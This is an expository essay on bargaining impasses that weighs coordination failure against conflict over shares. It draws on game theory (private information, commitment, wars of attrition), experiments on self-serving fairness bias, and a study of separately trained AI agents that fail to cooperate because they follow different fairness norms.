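Whether every efficient split is an equilibrium depends on the rules of the game. In Rubinstein's game of alternating offers, only one split is an equilibrium once empty threats are ruled out, so the players don't have to choose among equilibria. Vanderschraaf objects that the rational-choice approach to bargaining assumes players know too much. He also cites an example by Osborne and Rubinstein in which a three-player version of the game can end at any efficient division. A unique equilibrium is therefore a special case, and many real negotiations probably don't have one.

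The regret premise is less secure when demands are higher than 60–60. In a failed demand game, the most an agent could have gained by changing its own demand is 100 minus the other's demand. That is 40 units each at 60–60, 10 at 90–90, and nothing at 100–100. Two agents who both demand everything therefore have no regrets, and the argument does not apply to them. If one demands 100 and the other 60, only the first has cause for regret.

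One answer is that the equilibrium at 100–100 is fragile, since a little doubt about the other's demand is enough to upset it. A second answer comes from Lewis's definition, which allows coordination problems to contain equilibria that are not coordination equilibria. Mutual demands of 100 are an equilibrium of this sort, because either agent would have gained if the other had backed down. This may justify classifying the game as a coordination problem, but it does not make the impasse a mismatch, because each agent may have predicted the other perfectly.

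An agent that expects to bargain again may not regret holding out either. Schelling describes a negotiator who refuses to concede because the other side would then expect concessions in later dealings. Suppose an agent loses 40 units today by holding out but raises its share from 40 to 60 in every later deal. It recovers the loss after two deals and comes out ahead from the third. It may therefore still be glad it refused, even if it learns afterwards that the other agent had demanded 60 today.

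But a reputation for firmness helps only if the other side later gives way. If both agents hold out today because each expects the other to yield tomorrow, at least one of them is wrong, and the same mismatch appears over the whole series of deals. The objection succeeds when each agent's plan is the best reply to what the other does throughout. Then neither has cause for regret, and they are in a bad equilibrium, as when both hunters in a stag hunt chase hares. Some people would call that a coordination failure too, but the regret argument does not show that it is one.

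A more serious worry is that the mistaken beliefs may be wishful. When both agents demanded 60, each expected the other to settle for 40, so each erred in its own favour. Two friends who don't care which station entrance they meet at can also guess wrong, but they have no reason to expect one entrance over the other. Someone who sees the impasse as a conflict over shares can therefore accept that expectations failed to match and add that the conflict explains the mismatch.

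Impasses alone are weak evidence of wishful thinking, because players with accurate beliefs also clash sometimes. In the mixed equilibrium of the game with demands of 40 and 60, both players ask for 40 in four plays out of nine and both ask for 60 in only one. If players in that game clash more often than they both hold back, mixed play with correct beliefs is a poor explanation. In the heads-or-tails game, however, both players insist 36% of the time and both give way 16% of the time, so it is normal for clashes to be more frequent than mutual concessions.

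The stakes can also matter when a belief is not wishful. In the Scheduling Game, each principal had a decent reason to expect a flexible opponent, and it acted on that belief because its favourite slot was worth three times as much to it as the other's. If both slots had been worth 2 to both principals, a guaranteed meeting in the other's slot would have been at least as good for each as gambling on its own. The principals would also have met if one had known that the other would insist, because it would then have settled for 1. The clash depended both on a wrong belief, as the coordination reading holds, and on the two sides wanting different things.

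## The argument that an impasse is a conflict

The two agents who each demanded 60 of 100 units guessed wrong about each other, but they also wanted different splits. The argument for calling their impasse a conflict starts from what they wanted:

1. Along the Pareto frontier, one agent's gain is the other's loss.
2. Each agent picks its demand in order to get more at the other's expense.
3. Asking for more raises the risk of no deal, and each agent accepts some of that risk as the price of a larger share.
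4. Agents who understood each other perfectly would therefore still fail some of the time.
5. So the impasse is a conflict over shares.

In his 1956 essay, Schelling separates two aspects of bargaining. In the "efficiency" aspect, the parties look for changes that help both, as when an insurer offers a client cash instead of repairing the car. In the "distributional" aspect, more for one means less for the other. According to the argument above, bargainers fail because of the distributional aspect.

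*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) models the trade-off in the third premise. Two players each choose how tough to be. Being tougher brings a larger share but also a higher risk that talks break down. The game has a single equilibrium, in which the players split the surplus equally.

Suppose two players bargain over 100 units, and each chooses a level of toughness from 0 to 1. Each player's share of the surplus equals its share of the total toughness, and the chance of breakdown is the average of the two levels. In equilibrium both choose 0.5, so talks break down half the time and each player averages 25 units. If both chose 0.25, talks would break down a quarter of the time and each would average 37.5. But then either player could raise its own average to about 42 by choosing 0.46 instead. Each player correctly predicts the other's choice in equilibrium, and there is only one equilibrium,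 so miscoordination can't explain the loss.

However, the model simply assumes that toughness can end the talks for good. Two bargainers who find that their demands add up to 120 could keep talking.

### Why opposed interests are not enough

In Rubinstein's game of alternating offers, the players agree immediately, even though their interests are as opposed as in the demand game. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, notes that immediate agreement is typical when the players know everything relevant and can propose any split.

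The economist John Hicks raised a similar puzzle about strikes. If a union and an employer can both foresee how a strike will end, they could sign that settlement at the start and avoid the cost of the strike. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell describes how political scientists came to ask the same question about war. Fighting destroys part of what the sides are fighting over, so both would do better to agree on the likely result without a war.

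The first two premises can therefore be true even if the players waste nothing. The argument also needs a reason why bargainers who want more would run a real risk of getting nothing. Powell writes that research on war has emphasised private information and commitment problems. In that research, a commitment problem usually means that a side can't bind itself to a promise, such as a promise not to exploit a later gain in strength. Schelling's bargainers, by contrast, can bind themselves to a demand, and may do so too firmly to reach a deal. Bargainers may also hold out because they expect the other side to give in first.

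### Private information

Suppose a seller and a buyer bargain over one object. The seller's cost of parting with it may be anything from $0 to $100, with every amount equally likely, and the same is true of its value to the buyer. Each knows only their own figure. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a game in which each writes down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is higher than the seller's, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise there is no sale.

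If both wrote down their true figures, they would trade whenever the buyer valued the object more than the seller. But each can gain by shading the truth. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found,

seller's price = ⅔ × cost + $25,

buyer's price = ⅔ × value + $8.33.

A seller with a cost of $40 asks for $51.67, and a buyer with a value of $60 offers $48.33. They don't trade, although any price between $40 and $60 would have left both better off.

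In setting a price, the seller weighs a better deal against the risk of losing the sale. In this equilibrium, buyers' offers are spread evenly from $8.33 to $75, so 35% of them exceed the seller's price of $51.67. If the seller asks for one dollar more, the sale price in those cases rises by 50 cents, an average gain of 17.5 cents across all offers. But about 1.5% of the time, the higher price prevents a sale that would have earned the seller $11.67, an average loss of 17.5 cents. At any lower price, the seller would gain by asking for more.

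Under the two formulas, the parties trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25. Half of all pairs have something to gain from trading, and the pairs with a gap of at least $25 make up ½ × (¾)² = 9/32 of the total. So 9/16 of the worthwhile deals go through, and 7/16, or about 44%, fail. The failed deals are the ones with the least to gain. If every worthwhile deal went through, the average gain across all pairs would be $16.67, and the failures cost $2.60 of that, or about 16% of the surplus.

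Better rules cannot always avoid these losses. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that no rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade if three conditions hold: the range of the seller's possible costs overlaps the range of the buyer's possible values, with every figure in each range possible; either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose; and no outsider puts in money.

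Their proof examines only schemes in which both sides report their figures honestly, because any outcome that bargainers can reach in equilibrium under other rules is also possible under such a scheme. A coordinator could ask each side for its true figure and then carry out the strategy that side would have followed in equilibrium. A side that gained by lying to the coordinator would also have gained by changing its strategy in the original game, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

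Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that when values and costs lie between $0 and $100, the average gap between value and cost among pairs that trade must be at least $50 under any rules. If every worthwhile deal went through, this average would be only $33.33, so some of those deals must fail. In the equilibrium of the split-the-difference game, the average gap is exactly $50, and no other rules would yield a larger total gain on average.

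Each side in this game correctly predicts the other's strategy and lacks only the other's private figure. Talking may not reveal it, because a seller with a cost of $20 would gain by claiming a cost of $40. If the same company owned both sides and they cared only about its total profit, they would have no reason to lie and would make every worthwhile trade. The failures therefore depend on the sides' opposed interests. They also depend on ignorance, since two sides who knew each other's true figures would no longer have this reason to fail. So the fourth premise holds here only if "understanding each other" means knowing the other's strategy and not its private figure.

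The theorem also has limits. If sellers' costs never exceeded $40 and buyers' values never fell below $60, a fixed price of $50 would suit every pair. A fixed price can also work when only a few costs and values are possible. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3, so a price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2014), Garratt and Pycia allowed the object's worth to a trader to depend on how much money the trader has. They found that efficient trade is possible if private information does not affect the traders' preferences too strongly.

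The theorem also does not apply to the two agents with 100 units, because both know that a deal is possible and how much it is worth.

### Binding oneself to a demand

Bargainers with no private information can still reach an impasse if they make it too costly to back down. In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than keep the house has to accept.

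Schelling thought that negotiators often use less artificial versions of this tactic. Union leaders who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less than $2. The leaders then can't accept a low offer even if they want to. Similarly, a company's board can authorise its agent to pay at most $16,000, and then not meet again for several months.

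The danger is that both sides will commit to a demand. Schelling imagined bargainers who make binding offers by letter. One may sign an offer before the other's letter arrives, and then both are committed to incompatible demands. When they signed, both knew that this could happen.

The economist Vincent Crawford formalised this risk in 1982. Dutta (2011) restates his model in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*. Two players announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player privately learns what it would cost to back down. With probability *q*, the cost is more than the whole surplus, so the player stands firm. Otherwise, backing down costs nothing. Dutta's slightly altered version always has an equilibrium in which the players get nothing with probability *q*². If *q* is below one half, they risk getting nothing in every equilibrium.

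A simpler game shows each side's incentives. Two agents will split 100 units equally unless one of them binds itself to a larger demand. Each may try to bind itself to 60, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If only one agent is bound, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both are bound, they get nothing.

If the other agent does not try, an agent that tries averages 50 + 10*q* units, which is always more than 50. If the other agent does try, the averages are

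50(1 − *q*²) for trying as well,

50 − 10*q* for not trying.

Trying is better if 50*q*² is less than 10*q*, which is true whenever *q* is below 0.2.

When *q* is below 0.2, an agent does better by trying, whether or not the other tries. Both therefore try, and each averages less than the 50 units it would have had if neither had tried, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Here the fourth premise holds without qualification, since an agent would try even if it knew the other's plan. But the loss is small. At *q* = 0.1, the agents reach an impasse 1% of the time and average 49.5 units each, and the impasse rate stays below 4% for all *q* below 0.2.

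Above 0.2, the best choice depends on what the other agent does. At *q* = 0.5, the average payoffs are:

| | Do not try | Try |
|---|---|---|
| **Do not try** | 50, 50 | 45, 55 |
| **Try** | 55, 45 | 37.5, 37.5 |

This is a game of Chicken with two pure-strategy equilibria. In each, only one agent tries to bind itself, and there is no impasse. But the agents still have a coordination problem, now over which of them gets to bind itself. If each expects the other to hold back, both try, and they end with nothing a quarter of the time.

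The threshold depends on how much the agents ask for. If each can try to bind itself to 90 instead of 60, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.8. At *q* = 0.5, each agent now tries to bind itself regardless of what it expects the other to do, and together they lose a quarter of the surplus on average. Larger demands therefore make the conflict reading more plausible. Dutta describes a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen in which both sides try to bind themselves to the entire surplus. Tatur finds in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that as the sides' power to commit shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches a generalised version of Nash's solution.

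In the worked example, the chance that an agent ends up bound does not depend on how much it demands. Dutta's main objection to such models is that this chance often should depend on the demand, because a greedier demand leaves the other side with less to gain by conceding and so makes it more likely to stand firm. Dutta studied a version in which the cost of backing down can take any value in a range and both sides observe it almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. If both face the same cost, the side with the smaller demand has the advantage in any clash, so each wants to demand less than the other and the risk of impasse disappears. The risk also disappears if the two costs are independent and high costs are likely enough.

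Dutta thinks this version fits many public disputes. In India, the campaigner Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill. Rallies and opinion polls soon showed that Hazare would lose more credibility by backing down than the government would, and the government gave way. But Dutta finds that the players can still end with nothing, even when both sides' costs of backing down become public before either decides whether to concede. This can happen if each side's cost is either zero or more than the whole surplus.

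### Holding out for a better split

Even a side that can back down at any time may prefer to wait. In a *war of attrition*, a standoff hurts both sides until one concedes the prize to the other. Fearon models negotiations between states this way. Two states can cooperate on either of two deals, but each prefers a different one. After they settle on a deal, each could still gain in the short run by cheating, so they also have to enforce it.

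Suppose that cooperation is worth 100 units a year indefinitely, that the states can split it only 60–40 or 40–60, and that they get nothing while they hold out. A state that concedes gets 40 units a year from then on, so it forgoes 40 units for each year it waits. If the other state concedes first, the waiting state gets 60 units a year instead of 40. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the extra 20 units a year are worth 20/0.10 = 200 units today. Waiting therefore breaks even if the other state concedes at a rate of 40/200, or 20% a year. In equilibrium both states concede at this rate, so the standoff ends at a rate of 40% a year and lasts 2.5 years on average.

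If the states care more about the future and discount it at only 5%, the extra payments are worth 400 units. Each state then concedes at a rate of 10% a year, and the average standoff lasts five years. More generally, if *g* is the difference between a state's better and worse shares, as a fraction of the whole, and *r* is the discount rate, the average delay is

*g* / (*r*(1 − *g*)).

Fearon's full model also includes direct costs of not cooperating, which shorten the delay.

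Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily if they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats has more future cooperation to lose. Fearon accepts this as an account of how states enforce a deal, but adds that a long future also makes a better split worth waiting for. But the longer delay need not waste a larger fraction of the surplus. In the example, each state's expected payoff is worth the same as conceding at once, which is 40 units a year, so together they lose 20% of the surplus's present value at either discount rate.

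Fearon supports the model with cases and rough comparisons, not a systematic test. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the key concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. Border disputes, where states expect any settlement to last, often drag on for years. States also often reach short-lived agreements, such as joint action to steady a currency, which the model predicts they should settle faster.

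The early Cold War arms race is a more contested case. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred the race to any agreement they could have reached. If so, there was no surplus to lose, and the failure to agree was not an impasse in the narrow sense. Fearon instead sees a costly standoff that American leaders expected to win. He cites a 1955 memo in which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return.

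The war of attrition also has equilibria in which one state concedes immediately and no surplus is wasted. If both states expected the same state to concede, there would be no standoff, so with full information the delay is partly a coordination failure. Fearon describes bargaining as coordination with conflicting interests. He acknowledges that limiting the states to two deals is probably the model's most restrictive assumption, since with full information and many possible splits they would typically agree at once.

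Private information can bring the standoff back. If one state doesn't know how much the other suffers without a deal, the other can hold out to show that it suffers little. Fearon notes that this can happen even when the states can divide the surplus however they like. He cites work by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul in which bargainers are unsure of each other's strategies. In their model, if offers can follow each other quickly, the bargaining comes to resemble a war of attrition under almost any rules. Commitments can have a similar effect. In Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), *Tough negotiations*, negotiators can bind themselves to offers, the commitments lapse at random times, and the outcome is again a war of attrition.

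### States on the frontier

The political scientist Stephen Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), studied how states dealt with broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite observation of the earth. He concluded that their main difficulty was that they disagreed over which point on the Pareto frontier to choose, not that they were stuck with an outcome that was worse for everyone. He explained the results by the states' interests and relative power.

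Krasner's findings support the first two premises, because the states did fight over shares. They provide less evidence about why bargaining fails. States that argue about which point on the frontier to choose may still reach the frontier, with the more powerful state getting the point it prefers. States did create common rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, though not for broadcasting.

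Fearon objects to treating such cases as either coordination problems or Prisoner's Dilemmas, since states usually have to agree on a deal and then enforce it. He also points to a bias in the evidence. States have little reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect the other side to break, so the negotiations scholars can observe are mostly ones in which cheating is a manageable problem. Disputes over shares will therefore look like the main obstacle, even if fear of cheating prevented many other negotiations from starting.

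### How deliberate the impasse is

All of these bargainers want a deal, but they choose actions that they know might prevent one, much as a driver who speeds accepts a higher risk of a crash without intending one. Whether "deliberate" is a fair description depends on what they knew and whether they could still have changed course.

The argument fits the seller with private information least well. A seller with a cost of $40 who asks for $51.67 knows that there is a 25% chance of losing a worthwhile sale, because the buyer's value may lie between $40 and $65. The seller accepts that risk to get a better price. But when a sale falls through, the seller can't tell whether a worthwhile deal existed, because the buyer's value stays hidden.

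Commitment is more deliberate, because the bargainer gives up its own power to prevent an impasse. When *q* is below the threshold, a bargainer would commit even if it knew that the other side was committing too. Above the threshold, it would hold back if it knew that the other side would try to commit, so a clash may come from a wrong guess about who would give way.

In a war of attrition, each side can end the standoff at any time by conceding and chooses not to, so the delay is deliberate. But holding out makes sense only while the other side might concede soon. A side that knew its rival would never concede would accept the worse deal immediately.

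## When each side has its own standard of fairness

Two parties can fail to agree even when both want only a fair deal, rather than a larger share as in the cases so far. Suppose A and B play the demand game over 100 tokens, each worth $1 to A and $3 to B. A thinks a fair division gives both the same amount of money, so A asks for 75 tokens, which would leave B 25 and give each $75. B thinks a fair division gives both the same number of tokens, so B asks for 50, which would give A $50 and B $150. The demands total 125 tokens, so both get nothing.

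Neither side asked for more than its own rule allows, and both rules have a serious defence. A can say that tokens matter only for the money they bring. B can reply that A did no more than B to earn the tokens, and that B's better exchange rate takes nothing from A. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this *normative disagreement*, meaning disagreement over which principle should decide among deals that would benefit both parties.

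### Four rules for a fair split

Economists have proposed several such principles. Let V₁ and V₂ be what the two parties get from a deal, d₁ and d₂ what they get without one, and M₁ and M₂ the most each could get from any deal. In the token example, d₁ and d₂ are zero, M₁ is $100 and M₂ is $300.

| Rule | Choose the efficient deal that | Tokens for A, B | Dollars for A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | maximises V₁ + V₂ | 0, 100 | 0, 300 |
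| Egalitarian | maximises the smaller of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂ | 75, 25 | 75, 75 |
| Nash | maximises (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) | 50, 50 | 50, 150 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | makes (V₁ − d₁)/(M₁ − d₁) equal to (V₂ − d₂)/(M₂ − d₂) | 50, 50 | 50, 150 |

If A gets *t* tokens, the Nash product is *t* × 3(100 − *t*), which is largest at *t* = 50. The factor of 3 does not change where the product peaks, so B's exchange rate does not affect the split. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975, gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain. Here that fraction is half, so A gets $50 of a possible $100 and B gets $150 of a possible $300.

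The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules can give different splits when some deals are ruled out. Suppose A may take at most 60 tokens. The Nash split stays at 50–50 because that deal is still available and, under Nash's axioms, removing other deals does not change the solution. But A's best possible gain has fallen to $60, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives A 37.5 tokens and B 62.5, which is 62.5% of the best possible gain for each.

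Stastny and colleagues list five properties that theorists have wanted from a fairness rule, and each of the four rules lacks at least one. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules require comparing one party's gains with the other's, which some theorists think is impossible. Under the Nash rule, a party can end up worse off because the available deals have improved. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, deals that nobody would choose can change the result. A and B could therefore study the whole literature and still disagree in good faith about which rule to use.

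### When fairness does not single out a deal

Stastny and colleagues define a *bargaining problem* as a game with several efficient equilibria over which the players' preferences conflict. They describe it as a "mixed-motive coordination problem", which is close to DiGiovanni and Clifton's usage.

A two-player game is *symmetric* if, for every pair of payoffs the players could get, they could also get that pair swapped. The version of Bach or Stravinsky with payoffs (2, 1) and (1, 2) is symmetric. If both players can see the same coin, none of the four rules ranks anything above tossing it to choose the concert, so fair-minded players have an obvious way to settle.

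The same is not true of the asymmetric version that Stastny and colleagues use:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The utilitarian rule picks Bach, with a total of 5 against 4. The egalitarian rule picks Stravinsky, where the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. The Nash product is 4 at either concert, but a fair coin toss between them gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, and the product of 4.5 is the highest that any odds can give. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also picks the coin toss, which gives each player three quarters of its best possible payoff. All three answers are defensible, and a player who acts on one can get nothing when paired with a player who acts on another.

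Fairness still rules out some equilibria. Stastny and colleagues imagine a game whose two efficient outcomes are (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second has a lower total, is more unequal and leaves the worse-off player with less, so a player who insists on it can't plausibly claim to be following an impartial rule. Normative disagreement is a problem only among outcomes that an impartial rule could plausibly support.

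### Training agents on different rules

Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of simple AI agents in four environments to see what happens when such players meet. They had in mind companies that train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without agreeing on a norm.

| Environment | Can fair-minded players disagree? | Can a player gain by cheating? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | no | yes |
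| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | yes | no |
| Coin Game | no | yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | yes | yes |

In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 for any coin it collects, but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour. Both do well if each collects only its own colour. In the bargaining version, some coins give a reward only if both players step on them together. Always collecting these shared coins gives the highest total reward but benefits one player more. Other coins are for one player alone, so the players can make their rewards more equal by letting the disadvantaged player collect some of those.

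Stastny and colleagues used two learning methods. The first is a form of tit-for-tat based on an explicit welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for the pair. The agent learns a cooperative way of playing that maximises this score, and a punishing way that minimises the opponent's reward. It cooperates until it detects a departure from cooperation, then punishes for a while. Some of these agents maximised the total reward, and others maximised the total minus a penalty for inequality. The second method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), has no explicit standard of fairness. A LOLA agent accounts for how its own adjustments will change what its opponent learns.

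The researchers then compared *self-play*, in which agents play partners they trained with, with *cross-play*, in which they play agents from separate training runs. They scored each pair from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best possible result under at least one of the welfare functions. A pair therefore lost no points for choosing one standard of fairness over another.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents also generally cooperated in cross-play, where they were paired with agents they had not trained with. In the two bargaining environments, agents did slightly worse in cross-play than with their training partners when both had the same welfare function, and much worse when their welfare functions differed.

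The size of the loss also depended on which player had which rule. In the bargaining Coin Game, two total-maximising agents scored 0.82 in cross-play and two inequality-averse agents scored 0.95. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 with the rules assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped. The low score probably came when each agent had the rule that suited its own position. A disadvantaged, inequality-averse player would collect some coins for itself, and a total-maximising partner would treat this as cheating and punish it. Stastny and colleagues observed this kind of misplaced punishment. With the rules swapped, each agent would be more generous than the other requires, so neither would have a reason to punish.

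The LOLA agents had no rule to disagree about, but they had a similar problem. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, separate training runs converged on different concerts. Each pair did well in self-play, but agents from different runs often failed to coordinate when paired. Companies that train their agents separately could therefore end up with incompatible norms without having chosen any.

This is an early result from small networks that could not communicate and had exact information about each other's rewards. The researchers also discarded runs in which an agent trained to maximise the total had learned the equal outcome instead, so the two groups were more distinct than they might be in practice. The experiment shows that differing norms can be enough to cause failure, but it does not show how often negotiators who can exchange reasons would fail this way.

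### Agents that can change their rule

Stastny and colleagues also built *norm-adaptive* agents, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Each has a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one, and plays as follows:

1. It picks a welfare function from its set and cooperates on that basis.
2. If the opponent departs from this, it checks whether the opponent is simply following a different welfare function. If so, it redraws from its own set.
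3. If the opponent's behaviour looks like cheating instead, it punishes.

The order matters because the original tit-for-tat agent could not tell disagreement from cheating. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, it did not treat a mismatch as cheating, but it had no other way to respond, so it kept going to the wrong concert.

An agent that has two welfare functions in its set and redraws at random has an even chance of matching a fixed opponent each time, so it needs two draws on average. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common. In the bargaining Coin Game, the mixed pair that scored 0.12 reached 0.69 when the inequality-averse agent accepted both welfare functions, and 0.91 when the total-maximising agent did.

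But the other side can exploit this flexibility. An agent that accepts both rules ends up following the inequality-averse one whenever its opponent accepts nothing else. Suppose the principals in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky can each send a flexible agent or a rigid one that accepts only the concert its principal prefers. If two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert, and we ignore the rounds they lose before settling, the average payoffs are:

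| | Flexible | Rigid |
|---|---|---|
| **Flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Rigid** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of Chicken. The principals now have to settle which of them will be flexible, rather than which concert to choose.

As a compromise, an agent could accept both rules but draw the one it dislikes only one time in ten. It would then get its preferred concert more often against a flexible opponent, but against a rigid one it would need ten draws on average instead of two.

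Stastny and colleagues argue that no better design can remove this trade-off. Suppose each player sticks to a strategy from the equilibrium it prefers. The first player can't average more than 2 against the second player's strategy. If it could, it would gain by deviating to its own strategy from the Stravinsky equilibrium, so (2, 2) would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second player can't average more than 1. Two unexploitable agents that follow different norms can therefore get at most 2 and 1, which is worse for the pair than either concert. To do better, at least one of them must be open to exploitation.

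### People with unequal prizes

The economist Alvin Roth ran experiments much like the token example, with Michael Malouf in 1979 and with Keith Murnighan in 1982. Two people divided 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1% chance of winning that person's own prize. In the 1982 experiment, one prize was $20 and the other $5. Dividing the tickets equally gives both people the same chance of winning. Giving 20 tickets to the person with the $20 prize and 80 to the other gives both the same average winnings, $4.

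Nash's solution splits the tickets equally whatever the prizes, because each person can only win or lose and more tickets only raise the chance of winning. People who knew only their own prize did mostly split the tickets equally. When the person with the $5 prize knew both prizes, agreements clustered around two divisions, one with equal tickets and the other with equal average winnings. If each person had insisted on the division that favoured them, the person with the $5 prize would have asked for 80 of the 100 tickets and the other for 50, and they would have reached no deal.

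Roth later concluded that bargainers often disagree even in experiments that remove the most obvious sources of private information. McAdams (1998), in *Encyclopedia of Law & Economics*, quotes this conclusion but notes that most of the evidence comes from anonymous bargaining and that people who bargain face to face waste less.

When two fairness rules conflict, people often favor the one that benefits them. In a 1979 study by David Messick and Keith Sentis, people considered two workers, one who had worked seven hours for $25 and one who had worked ten hours. Equal hourly pay would give the second worker $35.71, and equal total pay would give $25. People who imagined that they had worked the ten hours thought, on average, that $35.24 was fair, while those who imagined that the other person had done so thought $30.29 was fair. The first average is close to equal hourly pay, which benefits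 the ten-hour worker, and the second is about halfway between the two rules.

### Self-serving judgments and failed settlements

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues ran experiments to test whether this *self-serving bias* causes impasses. Pairs of students played the plaintiff and the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case, and each knew the other had read them. They then guessed what a judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy, and said what settlement they thought was fair.

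In the negotiation that Autor (2006) describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, the students had 30 minutes, divided into six rounds. Each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every round that ended without a deal, up to $25,000. If they never settled, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. The surplus was the $50,000 in combined fees they would save by settling at once. Any immediate settlement between $5,560 and $55,560 would have left both sides better off than going to court.

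In earlier experiments, students with more biased guesses settled less often, but stubbornness might have caused both the bias and the failure to settle. The 1995 experiment addressed this by varying when students learned their roles. Half learned them before reading the case, and the other half after reading it and making their guesses. Students who knew their role from the start settled less often. Because the timing was assigned at random, differences in personality can't explain the result.

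In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) then tried to remove the bias. Of 49 pairs of business students, 23 first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. On average, plaintiffs expected the judge to award $4,676 more than defendants did in the pairs that listed weaknesses, and $21,783 more in the others. The instructions also told students that rulings are often worse than disputants expect, so some may have softened because they sensed what the researchers wanted. But in earlier work, simply telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune.

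Among the pairs that failed to settle, the two guesses differed by $41,800 on average. A pair with that gap could still see a gain from settling at the start, when settling would save $50,000 in fees. After one failed round, it would save only $40,000. If both sides believed their guesses, no settlement would then look better to both than the judge's ruling, so their bias could keep them from seeing the surplus that remained.

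Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their role before reading the case again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication a success, partly because the way students weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing their role. The bias probably causes some impasses, but the original experiments are a poor guide to how many.

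Evidence from other settings is consistent with this. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that simulated strikes lasted longer when the two sides had more biased views of a fair outcome. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also review a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Pay claims often depend on which districts are considered comparable, so the researchers asked both sides which districts were comparable to their own and linked differences in their answers to strikes. Autor points out that this was not an experiment and that the answers may have been strategic.

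### Sincere belief or cover

A bargainer who appeals to fairness may believe in the rule or may only be using it to justify a larger demand. One way to tell is to imagine the parties changing places, so that tokens were worth $3 to A and $1 to B. If A still believed in equal money, A would ask for only 25 tokens. If B still believed in equal tokens, B would ask for 50, and both demands could be met with 25 tokens left over. But if each had only been using whichever rule gave them more, each would adopt the other's rule, and their demands would again total 125 tokens.

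The tit-for-tat agents in the bargaining Coin Game were sincere by this test, since they followed the same rule in either position. That would explain why they clashed badly in one arrangement and hardly at all when they swapped positions.

People are harder to classify, because the students' judgments depended on a role they had received by chance. Yet they do not seem to have been lying. Their guesses were biased even though they were paid for accuracy, and listing weaknesses would not have changed the guess of someone who was exaggerating on purpose. Spamann (2024) cites work in which the bias persisted after people had given up their role and no longer had a reason to distort their judgments. Engel and Glockner (2014) report in *Role Induced Bias in Court* that an assigned role biases people's judgment even when they are told to be fair and objective. The best explanation is that these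 people's interests shaped what they sincerely believed.

If fairness is only a pretext, the impasse is a fight over shares, and the arguments about toughness and commitment apply unchanged. If both sides are sincere, neither is trying to gain at the other's expense, so the conflict argument loses its second premise. Whether the coordination argument then succeeds depends on how firmly they hold their rules. If A treats equal money as a guide to what B will probably accept, A would have asked for 50 tokens on learning of B's demand, and mismatched expectations caused the failure.

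But A might refuse an unfair deal even after learning that nothing better was available. Loewenstein told Scientific American, for *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, that people will often take a loss rather than accept a payoff they consider unfair. If A would rather have nothing than fewer than 75 tokens, and B would rather have nothing than fewer than 50, no division suits both. There is money to divide but no surplus in the sense that matters to them, so their failure to agree is not an impasse under the narrow definition.

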